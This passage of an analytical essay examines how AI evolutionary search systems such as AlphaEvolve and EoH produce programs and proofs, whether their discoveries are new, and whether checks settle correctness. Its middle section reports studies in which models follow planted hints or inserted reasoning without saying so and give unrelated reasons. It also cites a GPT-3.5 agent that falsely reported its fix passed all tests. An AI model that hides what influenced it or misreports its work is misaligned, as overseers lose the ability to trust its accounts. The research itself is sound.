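People who use these systems for long enough notice some patterns in how the model responds. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports on 67 problems that four mathematicians gave to AlphaEvolve. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, told Quanta Magazine that the system seemed to do better when the prompt included encouragement such as "You can do this", and added, "We don't know why." This is only an impression. A carefully measured pattern of this kind would be useful for forecasting, but even that would not explain why the model made a particular proposal.

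To understand the search, someone would have to look inside the network. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, points out that a trained network is fully transparent in a purely mathematical sense. Anyone who has its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, can inspect each one and recompute every step. But they generally cannot say what those numbers mean in terms of the problem, or how they combine to produce the output.

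Outsiders can't even start to understand AlphaEvolve's search, because Google keeps Gemini's weights private. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of work on where models' data comes from, treats such closed models as opaque for this reason and contrasts them with models whose weights are public. GigaEvo's experiments used Qwen3, whose weights are public, so a researcher could record all of the network's internal activity during a run, but would then face the problem that Duede describes.

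### Found or remembered?

Several public disputes have been about whether an AI's claimed discovery was already in the literature. One concerned AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices using 48 multiplications. Google DeepMind (2025) presented it as an improvement on Strassen's 1969 method, previously the best known "in this setting". *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a forum for users of the mathematics software Maple, pointed out that Abraham Waksman had a method using 46 in 1970.

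Both statements are correct. Waksman's method assumes that *ab* equals *ba* for any two entries. Complex numbers satisfy this, so 46 multiplications were already enough for a single pair of complex matrices. The assumption fails when the entries are themselves matrices, as they are in the main use of such recipes, which is to cut a large matrix into 16 blocks and multiply the blocks recursively by the same method. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) credits AlphaEvolve with the step from 49 to 48 for this stricter problem and gives a version that needs only fractions.

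Here, checking the literature could establish whether the result was new, but not where the model's ideas for the optimiser that found the recipe came from. Added noise and penalty terms are common techniques, so they presumably appeared many times in its training data.

The best-documented disputes concern problems the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Thomas Bloom lists them on a website and marks a problem "open" if he knows of no solution. In October 2025, OpenAI drew attention to ten of these problems in a way that led many readers to think GPT-5 had solved them. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about.

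In a later Google DeepMind project, Feng, Trinh and colleagues looked for such cases systematically by running a research agent called Aletheia on 700 problems marked open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia is not an evolutionary program search, but its results raise the same question about where a solution came from. Thirteen of its answers correctly addressed the intended problem. For five of these, Aletheia had found an existing solution in the literature. For another four, it had produced a solution that people later found was already in print. The remaining four seemed new, down from nine at an earlier stage of checking. Searching the literature and confirming what each problem really asked took longer than any other step, including checking the mathematics.

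For the four rediscoveries, Feng and colleagues checked the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to make sure it had not copied the published solution directly. They could not rule out that the model had absorbed the solution during training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". One of the four problems turned out to be a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another is answered by an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, though its authors seem not to have noticed. The model might have read sources like these during training, but the logs of its reasoning can't show whether it did.

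AI has also solved problems that had no finished solution for a model to remember. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists three AI-solved Erdős problems that were famous in their fields and had been the subject of many papers. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a solution that GPT-5.4 Pro produced from a single prompt, apparently with a method new to problems of that kind. The models may still have drawn on known pieces. *FrontierMath Erdős* borrows a spectrum from the mathematician Terence Tao, with reproducing a solution from the training data at one end and applying or recombining known techniques, as human researchers also do, towards the other. Adamczewski and Bloom add that experts can take considerable time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged old one.

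Software can do part of this work. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches a language model's training data, which runs to trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read, for passages that match the model's output word for word. This works better for quotations and copied code than for ideas, since a program can reuse a technique without sharing a line with the technique's original source. It also requires access to the training data. The Allen Institute for AI, which led the work, publishes the data for its OLMo models, but Google does not publish Gemini's. An outsider trying to trace an idea in an AlphaEvolve program can search the public literature for something similar and check whether it was in the prompt.

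### A transparent loop around an opaque model

So a search can be open to inspection in some ways and closed in others. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes knowing which algorithm a system follows, knowing how its code carries out that algorithm, and knowing what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and the data. A person can have any one of these without the others. The table applies the three levels to an evolutionary search and to the language model inside it.

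| Level | The loop | The trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Choose parents, build a prompt, test the reply, store it | Unknown, because training produced it and nobody wrote it down |
| Realisation in code | Published for OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GigaEvo; private for AlphaEvolve | Engineers know the code that runs the network, but not how the weights carry out what the model has learned |
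| Particular run | Parents, prompts, scores and timings, if someone kept them | The prompt and the reply; with public weights, every intermediate number as well |

Creel sets secrecy aside and asks what skilled people with full access could understand. By that standard, AlphaEvolve's loop is transparent at all three levels to the engineers who run it, while the model inside it is not transparent to anyone at the first two. Creel also notes that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that does the learning and one that the learning produces. So the question of where in the training data an idea came from is also about a run, the one that trained the model.

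No part of the process was opaque when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer in the 1970s to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The proof required checking 1,834 cases. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* observes that at any moment they could in principle have said which case the computer was on and what it was doing with it, "just as we might". An engineer watching FunSearch could say which two programs were in the prompt and which island they came from, but between the prompt and the reply could say only that the model was running.

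Which level matters depends on the task, as *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) notes in summarising Creel. Reading the algorithm alone would not have revealed the unused 30 seconds in the EvoMaestro demonstration, because they were a fact about particular runs. *Transparency as Answerability* is about whether an answer reaches the people who need it, and deliberately leaves aside whether they can understand it. A lineage can therefore meet that standard and still leave its readers as lost as the participants in the EvoMaestro interviews.

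### What a complete record can lack

Classical genetic programming, which is much older than language models, is a good test of these distinctions because its search is transparent at all three of Creel's levels. It runs the same kind of loop, but it makes new programs by swapping randomly chosen pieces between good programs and making random changes. The random choices come from a formula that always yields the same sequence from the same starting number, so anyone who saves that number can replay the whole run exactly.

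A legible search process doesn't guarantee a legible program. Creel uses genetic programming as an example of a method whose products can be hard to understand, since they are often long and unintuitive.

Now suppose that a good idea turns up in such a run. Let each mutation pick one of 20 positions in a program and write one of 10 symbols there, with equal chances, and let the good idea be one particular symbol in one particular position. Each mutation of that program has a 1 in 200 chance of producing it. Over 1,000 mutations, the chance that it appears at least once is

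$$1 - \left(\tfrac{199}{200}\right)^{1000} \approx 99.3\%$$

This explains why the idea was almost bound to appear. The record shows which mutation produced it, and the evaluator's score explains why it survived. But only the random numbers explain why it came up on, say, the 412th attempt. The mutation would have been just as likely if it had ruined the program. There was no reason for proposing it, so a more detailed record would not reveal one.

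The language model in AlphaEvolve, by contrast, draws on the parent programs and the user's advice when it proposes a change. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes these mutations as "not random character flips". There may therefore be an answer to why the model proposed one change and not another. Perhaps a phrase in the prompt led to it, or a similar program in the training data. A file with every prompt, reply and score would not contain that answer.

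Chance still plays a part, because the model normally draws each token at random from a set of probabilities. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(\text{reply}) = \prod_i P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

Anyone with a model's weights can compute the probability of one exact reply to a prompt. The probability of an idea is harder to compute because the model could express it in countless ways, so in practice people would have to estimate it by running the same prompt many times. Understanding the mechanism would explain why an idea had, say, a 1 in 100 chance of appearing rather than 1 in a billion. Whether it appeared in a particular run would still depend on the random draw, as it does in genetic programming.

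How much a complete record leaves out therefore depends on how much the model contributes. If Romera-Paredes and colleagues are right that FunSearch's model mainly supplied varied, grammatical code, the comparison with random mutation is fairly close, and there may be little more to know about why the good ideas appeared. AlphaEvolve, however, uses far fewer proposals than FunSearch did. Richer prompts, which are recorded, account for some of that difference. But if the rest comes from a stronger model making better proposals, more of the explanation for a discovery now lies in the model, the one part of the process that the record doesn't cover.

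## Whether a model's stated reasons explain its proposals

The record of a search leaves out what happened inside the model, but it often includes the model's own explanations. *Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) describes EoH, a system that makes these explanations part of the search. EoH keeps a few sentences of English with every Python function, though its evaluator runs only the code. It prompts the model to describe a new rule in one sentence before writing the code. Some prompts include five parents with their descriptions and instruct the model to find their common idea before designing something different. Others instruct it to modify one parent, change its settings or remove redundant parts.

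The descriptions improve the search. Liu and colleagues compared EoH with three variants on bin packing, running each three times with GPT-3.5 as the proposer.

| What the model sees of the parents | What it writes | Average bins above a theoretical minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 2.57% |
| Descriptions | A description, then code in a separate request | 2.13% |
| Both | A description, then code in a separate request | 0.85% |
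| Both (EoH) | Both together | 0.66% |

So the descriptions influence later programs, but they don't have to be accurate, because a vague or mistaken description can still lead the model to write good code.

### A "penalty" that raises the score

EoH's best bin-packing program is for the same stream of items as c14, and as in FunSearch, each item goes to the bin with the highest score. For an item of size $s$ and a bin with $b$ units free, the score is

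$$\frac{b}{(e^{b-s}+0.7)\,e^{b-s}} + \frac{s}{b}\sqrt{b-s} + k$$

where $k$ is 0.8 if $b > 4s$ and 0.3 otherwise. The first term matters only when the item almost exactly fills the bin. The comment on the line that adds $k$ reads "hybrid adjustment term to penalize large bins". Yet the bins with the most room get 0.8 and the others get 0.3, so the adjustment favours large bins. For an item of size 20, it changes which bin wins:

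| Bin | Score without $k$ | Score with $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 45 units free | 2.22 | 2.52 |
| 85 units free | 1.90 | 2.70 |
| 100 units free (empty) | 1.79 | 2.59 |

Bins with 22 to 80 units free score no more than 2.54. An item of 20 therefore goes into an empty or nearly empty bin, unless it would leave at most one unit free in another bin.

More charitably, the comment may refer to the middle term of the formula, to which the line in question adds $k$. That term does fall once a bin's free space is more than twice the item's size. But for items of 50 or more, it keeps rising all the way to an empty bin, and for small items $k$ more than makes up for the fall.

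The model may have written the comments, or someone may have added them when preparing the code for print. The model did write the one-sentence description, which lists the program's ingredients, including a utilization ratio and an exponentially decaying factor, and calls their sum a weighted average. The description doesn't indicate which bins will be chosen. Herrmann and Pallez find the formula less opaque than c14 because each bin's score depends only on that bin and the item. They still judge it "largely hard to explain", particularly the condition $b > 4s$. With a capacity of 100, that condition can hold only for items smaller than 25, which make up about 15% of the stream.

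### How it works and why the model proposed it

The comment could be making either of two claims. One is about the program, and says that this line lowers the scores of large bins. Anyone can test that by working through the arithmetic, or by deleting the line and checking where the items go. The claim is false for the adjustment itself.

The other claim, about the proposal, is that the model added this line to penalize large bins. That could be true even though the line does the opposite, because the model may have reversed the penalty's sign by mistake, as a programmer might after forgetting that high scores win. Running or altering the program can't settle whether this happened.

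A stated reason can also correctly explain why a change helps the program without being the reason the model proposed it. In AlphaEvolve's image-classifier example, the model wrote that a network with three blocks of layers needed more capacity, then raised the number of blocks to six. An engineer can check whether the extra blocks help by removing them. But the model may have chosen six because similar networks in its training data had six, and mentioned capacity because people often do when they enlarge a network.

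To test a claim about why a model made a proposal, researchers have to experiment on the model, for example by changing the prompt and seeing whether the proposal changes. Reading more explanations is not enough because, as *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out, a model asked to explain an earlier answer produces the explanation in a separate computation, which may never use whatever drove the answer. If the explanation omits a factor known to have changed the answer, the transcript doesn't show whether the second computation ignored that factor or used it without naming it.

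### Flint and Christiano on stories

Alex Flint's essay *Search versus design* (2020) gives a general reason to expect trouble with explanations of programs found by search. Flint contrasts two ways of engineering, search and design. In search, people specify an objective, and an automatic process tries many candidates and keeps the best. In design, people build something from parts they understand, and keep reorganising it so that they can describe each part briefly. For example, a programmer who has written a complicated routine for finding the lowest point of a curve will wrap it in a function, document its inputs and outputs, and forget the details.

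Flint calls such a description a helpful story if it is both simple and accurate. A simple story is easy for people to grasp, though it is not always the shortest. An accurate story is one people can rely on without harm or surprise. The EoH comment is inaccurate in this sense, because anyone who relied on it would be surprised to see small items going into empty bins.

Search works without stories, because trial and error is just as effective on tangled code. Flint argues that most programs that could do a given job are tangled, so selecting only for performance will usually produce a tangled one. Fitting a story to that program afterwards is much harder than developing the program and its story together. Without a story, people can judge an artifact only by testing it from outside. Flint thinks that is enough for simple artifacts, but not for an aircraft or a sophisticated AI system.

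This argument fits neural networks, Flint's main concern, better than it fits evolved programs. Language models learn from code that people wrote to be read, so their proposals are far from a random sample of all working programs. c12 did have a simple and accurate explanation, although it took outside experts to state it in full. c14 is closer to what Flint predicted.

Responding to the essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether an artifact works because of its story, as in design, or because of the evaluation, as in search. He granted that most things work for both reasons, since designers also test and revise. But he doubted that searching for an artifact and a helpful story together would help. The story still wouldn't be the reason the artifact worked, and the result might be about as unsafe as an artifact without a story.

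Flint replied that a story only has to be true and doesn't have to play any causal role. An air conditioner's instruction manual, for example, doesn't make the machine work, and the manufacturer may well have written it after building the machine. But Flint agreed that joint search would fail, because a search algorithm doesn't understand what it is building and so can't judge whether a story about it is true.

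EoH is a joint search of this kind. Its descriptions affect the code, since the model has each description in front of it when it writes the function. But the evaluator never compares the two, so a wrong description survives as long as its code scores well. *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design* (2026) takes the idea further with a system in which the model first evolves general knowledge about the problem and then turns that knowledge into code. The paper suggests that this could make the results easier to interpret, because the knowledge exposes the principles behind each program. But here too, the scores measure only how well the code performs.

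Flint's objection has a possible answer for claims about the program. The evaluator could give the description to a second model, have it write a program from the description alone, and measure how often the two programs choose the same bin. A sentence stating c12's two thresholds would do well on this test, and EoH's list of ingredients would probably do badly. A search that rewarded agreement would favour accurate descriptions of programs, whether or not the model's stated reasons for proposing those programs were true.

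### Do models mention what influenced them?

Researchers can test a model's stated reasons for an answer if they control one of the answer's causes. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Each model answered every question first without hints and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model's own earlier reply, and another to a stolen answer key. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer, and Young checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

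It did so in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models were not clearly better. The rate was 79.4% for the stolen answer key but only 35.5% for the supposed earlier reply.

The figures depend heavily on how researchers measure acknowledgment. When Young classified the same transcripts by another method, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, compared with 39% in a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, who used less explicit hints.

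Models also mentioned the hint far more often in their chains of thought than in their final answers. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned it, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same questions, hints and models, reports that 55.4% of influenced cases mentioned the hint only in the chain of thought and 11.8% mentioned it nowhere. The explanations that accompany AlphaEvolve's edits are part of the visible reply, so the figures for final answers are the closer comparison. Those figures may exaggerate the problem, though, because the models were asked only to pick an answer, not to explain what had influenced it.

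Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, did ask for an explanation. They used 50 requests for lists in which the models almost always included one particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence at the start of the model's chain of thought, giving either a plausible or an extreme reason to leave that item out. For Einstein, the plausible reason was that propagandists had exploited his name, and the extreme one was that he was human and the model hated humans. Across the 50 requests, the expected item appeared in over 99% of lists without the inserted sentence and in 7% to 44% with it, depending on the model and the reason. They then asked each model why the item was missing.

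| Model | Acknowledged the plausible reason | Acknowledged the extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

When the models did not acknowledge the inserted reason, they usually gave an unrelated one, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. The percentages seem to include lists that kept the item, so the rates for lists that changed are probably somewhat higher.

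The same experiment shows that text in the chain of thought can change what a model does. A reason that a model writes before its code, as in EoH, may therefore be a cause of the code. But this would not explain why the model wrote that reason.

Failures like these also occur without planted text. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for answers in which a model takes an illogical shortcut and presents it as sound reasoning. Human checkers confirmed such shortcuts on 13 of 69 questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and on 5 of 114 with extended thinking on. In each case, the same model flagged a step as clearly illogical when it reviewed the answer in a separate session.

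### Comparing reasons with choices

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared the reasons that models gave with their pattern of choices. They tested four families of models, each with and without extended reasoning, on choices between two options. Each option had a low, medium or high rating on four attributes. For software, these were capability, ease of adoption, reliability and maintainability. The model had to choose an option and name the attribute that mattered most. From 400 such problems, Freedman and Toni fitted a formula for each model's choices:

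$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

Here $p$ is the probability of choosing option A, $d_f$ is how far A leads B on attribute $f$, and $\beta_f$ is the weight the model appears to give that attribute. The formula's estimate of what drove the predicted choice is the attribute whose $\beta_f d_f$ most strongly favours that choice.

On new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of choices. The attribute the model named matched the formula's estimate 61.0% of the time, or 55.9% for software. Picking one of the four attributes at random would match 25% of the time, so the stated reasons were informative. In many of the mismatches, two attributes mattered about equally.

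Freedman and Toni then took 314 cases in which the formula and the model's explanation identified different attributes, and removed one attribute at a time from the problem. Removing the formula's attribute changed the model's choice in 59.2% of these cases, while removing the attribute the model had named changed it in 36.0%. In these cases, a simple formula fitted from outside the model was a better guide to its choice than its explanation was.

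### From short answers to programs

A hint is one sentence that researchers can add or remove, but a proposed program depends on its parents, their scores, the instructions, the model's training and a random draw. A short stated reason will inevitably leave out most of these causes. The rates above therefore can't be used to estimate what percentage of AlphaEvolve's explanations are true, though they do show that a fluent and relevant explanation can leave out something that changed the output.

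The experiment closest to a proposer's situation tested influences that a model had to work out from raw material. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, asked 15 models questions on which people's values differ, and gave them clues to what the user believed. The clue was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails or browsing history, and it came either in the user's message or in a software tool's output.

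When an answer followed the user's view, Gema and colleagues checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded this less often when the clue to that view was raw material, and also less often when the clue came from a tool output rather than a user message. The gap between user messages and tool outputs ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

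A proposer in an evolutionary search also works from raw material, in this case parent programs and their scores, and has to infer what made the programs good. If the pattern for opinions also holds for code, the proposer's stated reasons will be least complete about how this material influenced it. The result for tools matters less for FunSearch, which puts everything in one prompt, than for newer systems in which agents run programs and read the output.

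Instructions to be more open helped only some models. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer. They then compared how often models followed a clue without recording the decision when the clue was in a user message and when it was in a tool output. The gap between the two rates narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became worse at disclosing clues in the user's message.

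*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to explain a decision by editing the input so that the decision would reverse, then checked whether it did. Larger models succeeded more often, so better models may give better explanations. When a prompt guided models with rationales, their edits became smaller and closer to what people would have picked, but reversed the decision less often. A developer who asks a proposer for better-argued reasons might similarly get more persuasive reasons that are no more accurate.

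Older models could be unreliable even about whether their code worked. In one case from *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025), an agent built on GPT-3.5 wrote that its fix had succeeded and passed every test, then wrote at the next step that the bug was still there. EoH's program came from the same generation of models, so its confused comment may not be representative of what current proposers write.

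Developers can also train models to give more accurate reasons. The method in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts a factor into the prompt and checks whether the decision changes. It then rewards the model for mentioning the factor if and only if the factor changed the decision. A model that mentions a factor it didn't use is also giving a false account, so *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) cautions against treating more frequent acknowledgment as proof of greater faithfulness.

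The same test would work on a proposer. To check the stated reason in the image-classifier example, a researcher could give the model the same prompt with a network that already has six blocks, or twelve. If the model still called the network too small and added blocks just as often, the number of blocks in the original network would not explain the change. Because replies vary at random, the researcher would need many replies to each version of the prompt, but wouldn't have to train any of the proposed networks.

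## Whether a program's origin bears on its correctness

A false account of why a model made a change does not make the change wrong. EoH's program packs items well whatever its comment says about penalizing large bins. If AlphaEvolve and a student wrote identical programs, both would be correct or both would be wrong. A program's origin can only affect how confident people should be that it is correct, and the size of that effect depends on what they have checked.

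### Duede's argument

Duede argues that the opacity of neural networks, real as it is, often does no harm in science. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. People are justified in accepting a scientific claim if the reasons for it meet the standards of the field.
2. A network's opacity weakens that justification only if those reasons include the network's output or its internal logic.
3. Researchers can use a network just to decide which ideas to pursue, and then support the resulting claim by other means, such as a proof.
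4. In such cases, the network's opacity does not weaken the justification.

The argument relies on a distinction that Duede traces to the philosophers Hans Reichenbach and, later, Karl Popper. The context of discovery covers how someone arrived at an idea, and the context of justification covers the reasons for accepting it. A mathematician might get a conjecture from a dream or from a neural network, but a referee has to check the same proof either way.

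Duede's main example comes from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected a link between two ways of describing a knot, one algebraic and one geometric. The algebraic description includes a whole number called the signature, and the geometric one consists of measurements of the space around the knot. A team trained a network to predict the signature from the measurements. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so a link probably existed. The team then tested how sensitive the predictions were to each measurement and found that they were most sensitive to three.

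From these three quantities the mathematicians defined a new one, the natural slope, and conjectured how it was related to the signature. They constructed awkward knots that broke their first version, revised it, and proved that some constant $c$ satisfies

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

for every hyperbolic knot $K$. Here $\sigma$ is the signature, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj measures how narrow that space gets. The proof doesn't mention the network. If the network had been right by accident, the mathematicians would have been lucky, but the theorem would still be true.

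Duede argues that the discovery didn't require any transparency into the network, because measuring the network's sensitivity concerns only the inputs, which were never opaque. Duede adds that the team could have found the same three quantities more slowly by trying different combinations of inputs. The proof itself doesn't use the sensitivity measurements.

Duede accepts that opacity is a problem when people treat a network's output as a finding in its own right, as when a doctor acts on a diagnosis that nobody can explain. Evolved programs can avoid this problem, even though the model writes what people use, if people trust them because of a check that anyone can repeat and not because of the model's internal logic. Premise 2 still applies in that case, and the argument then depends on how good the check is.

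### When a check settles the matter

Let "pass" mean that a program passed the evaluator's check, and let "history" stand for everything about how the search produced it, including what happened inside the model. The history is irrelevant to correctness when

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}, \text{history}) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass})$$

If the evaluator rejects every program that lacks the property in question, a program that passes has the property with probability 1, whatever its origin. Knowing the origin then adds no evidence about whether the program has that property.

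If a wrong program has even a small chance of passing, the history can matter a great deal. Suppose that every correct program passes, that a wrong one passes with probability $f$, and that the history shows a fraction $p$ of the model's proposals to be correct. Then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}, \text{history}) = \frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}$$

With $f = 0$, the probability that a passing program is correct is 100% for any $p$ above zero. With $f = 0.01$, it is 99% if half the proposals are correct, but only 9% if one in 1,000 is. In the second case, about 11 of every 1,000 proposals would pass, and ten of those would be incorrect.

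AlphaEvolve's recipe for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications shows what a conclusive check looks like. The principle is familiar from school algebra. To confirm that $(a+b)(c+d) - ac - bd$ always equals $ad + bc$, one multiplies out the brackets once and has no need to try any numbers. The matrix recipe forms 48 products, each a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix times a weighted sum of entries from the second. Every entry of the answer is then a weighted sum of those products. If $u$, $v$ and $w$ are the three sets of weights, the recipe is correct when

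$$\sum_{r=1}^{48} u_{ir}\,v_{jr}\,w_{kr} = T_{ijk}$$

for every entry $i$ of the first matrix, $j$ of the second and $k$ of the answer. $T_{ijk}$ is 1 if the textbook method multiplies entries $i$ and $j$ when it works out entry $k$, and 0 otherwise.

That makes 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations, which a computer can check exactly if the weights are exact numbers rather than rounded decimals. If they all hold, the recipe works for every pair of 4×4 matrices. The optimiser that found the weights relied partly on random noise, and nobody knows why Gemini wrote that optimiser as it did, but neither fact is a reason to doubt the recipe.

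The decisive check can be different from the one that guided the search. For the MAX-4-CUT gadget, it was the exhaustive check that Nagda and colleagues ran at the end.

### The Fourier transform and its Lean proof

Some claims cover infinitely many cases of different sizes, so no list of equations like the one above could settle them. They need a general proof, which software can also check. A 2026 result from OpenAI about the Fourier transform is an example.

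The discrete Fourier transform converts a list of N samples, such as points in an audio recording, into frequencies. The standard method, the fast Fourier transform of 1965, takes on the order of N log N operations. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the minimum is close to N√(log N). Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the result concerns linear circuits, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two values already available. The first half of the proof shows that every such circuit needs at least a constant times N√(log N) operations. The second half constructs circuits for which the power of the logarithm is as close to 1/2 as one likes. OpenAI wrote both halves in Lean, a proof-checking program, and an outsider has rebuilt and rechecked the formal proof.

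Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that OpenAI credits an unnamed internal model, which is too little information to tell whether the November result on the Fourier transform came from a generate-and-evaluate system. More is known about the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, which include an earlier and weaker result on the Fourier transform. According to the blogger thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, the company gave one model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and the model used an average of three hours of computing for each solution it found. Such a model may try and reject many ideas, but the account describes no separate evaluator that scores candidates and returns the best ones to the model. The November work may also have gone differently, since OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the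 model had been working since October on a companion result about matrix multiplication. The Fourier result therefore belongs here as an example of a checked proof and should not be counted as a success of evolutionary search.

Uncertainty about the theorem's origin does not affect whether it is true. Lean checks that every step follows from the assumptions, whoever or whatever wrote it. But a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about an earlier set of OpenAI results. In the Fourier case, that means checking that the Lean definitions of a circuit and its cost match the usual ones. This requires a little artifact legibility, but only in the statement. According to Kasanmascheff, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted that software can verify a proof before mathematicians understand its ideas.

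The theorem also doesn't establish how fast the algorithm is in practice. Cook (2026) described the October result in *Faster Fourier Transform* as faster "in some VERY theoretical sense". For a million samples, log N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, but the constant factors left out of the theorem could easily outweigh that difference.

The companion result on matrix multiplication shows how far a formal check can replace knowledge of the author. It establishes that no exact method for multiplying n × n matrices can have an exponent, the measure of how fast the work grows with n, below 2.25. This contradicts a preprint that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun had posted in September, which claimed an exponent of 2. Three proof checkers have since accepted OpenAI's formal proof for methods without division. Anyone satisfied that the formal statement means what it should can conclude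 that Sun's construction contains an error, without finding the error or knowing anything about the model.

Some results in the October batch had no Lean proof. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", and the three manuscripts that OpenAI later withdrew all lacked Lean proofs. The prompt matters for manuscripts without Lean proofs because it told the model to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if the problem was open, which encourages a confident proof whether or not the model has found a sound one.

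### How luck accumulates in a search

Most evaluators are less conclusive than Lean. A bin-packing evaluator runs each program on a sample of streams, and some programs will do well on the sample by luck. Luck matters little when people test a single program, but a search tests thousands and keeps the one that scores highest, so it tends to select for luck as well as quality.

Suppose a search produces 1,000 worthless candidates, none any better than the starting program, and the test has random errors with a standard deviation of one point. Every apparent gain is then an error, and the search picks the largest. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest of $N$ has an expected value of

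$$\sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,N\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a value below $x$.

| Candidates tested | Apparent gain of the best, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The best of 1,000 programs looks about 3.2 points better than it is. A gain that size would be impressive from a program tested on its own, but chance alone would produce it in the best of 1,000. Anyone who sees only the winning program and its score can't tell whether it was tested on its own or picked from 1,000.

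The losing candidates' scores help estimate how much of the winner's lead is real. If all 1,000 scores have a standard deviation of one point, the same as the test error, then error alone accounts for the spread and the winner's lead is probably due to chance. If the standard deviation is two points, the variance is four, of which the error contributes one. Assuming for simplicity that true quality also follows a normal distribution, about three quarters of the winner's lead over the average is likely to be real. A record that keeps only successful programs lacks the scores needed for this estimate.

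Evolution complicates the calculation. Many candidates are near-copies that will tend to pass or fail together, so 1,000 of them may count as far fewer independent attempts. But when every generation faces the same test cases, a program that scores well by luck also becomes a parent, and its descendants can build on whatever quirk suited those cases. The table therefore shows the rough size of the problem but can't be used to correct for it exactly.

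### Scaffolds that did worse than a vote

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reports this effect in searches for agent scaffolds. A scaffold is a program that answers a question through a series of calls to a language model, for example by asking for a draft and then a critique. The paper compares scaffolds from ShinkaEvolve, from an older system called ADAS, and from a baseline without evolution, which sampled 50 working scaffolds independently and kept the best. All the scaffolds called the same small model, GPT-4.1 nano.

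Each search chose its winner by score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. The winners were then tested on the 2025 AIME. In both years, the scores came from three attempts at each question.

Every winner's accuracy fell by more than 10% between the two exams. The 2025 exam may have been harder, but majority voting, a much simpler method, lost only about 5%. Majority voting runs the model on the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. It also beat all the evolved and sampled scaffolds on the 2025 exam.

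The 2024 exam provides more telling evidence. When Gideoni and colleagues ran the winning scaffolds on it again, with ten attempts per question, the scaffolds scored lower than they had during the searches. The questions were the same, so difficulty can't explain the drop, and the first scores were partly luck.

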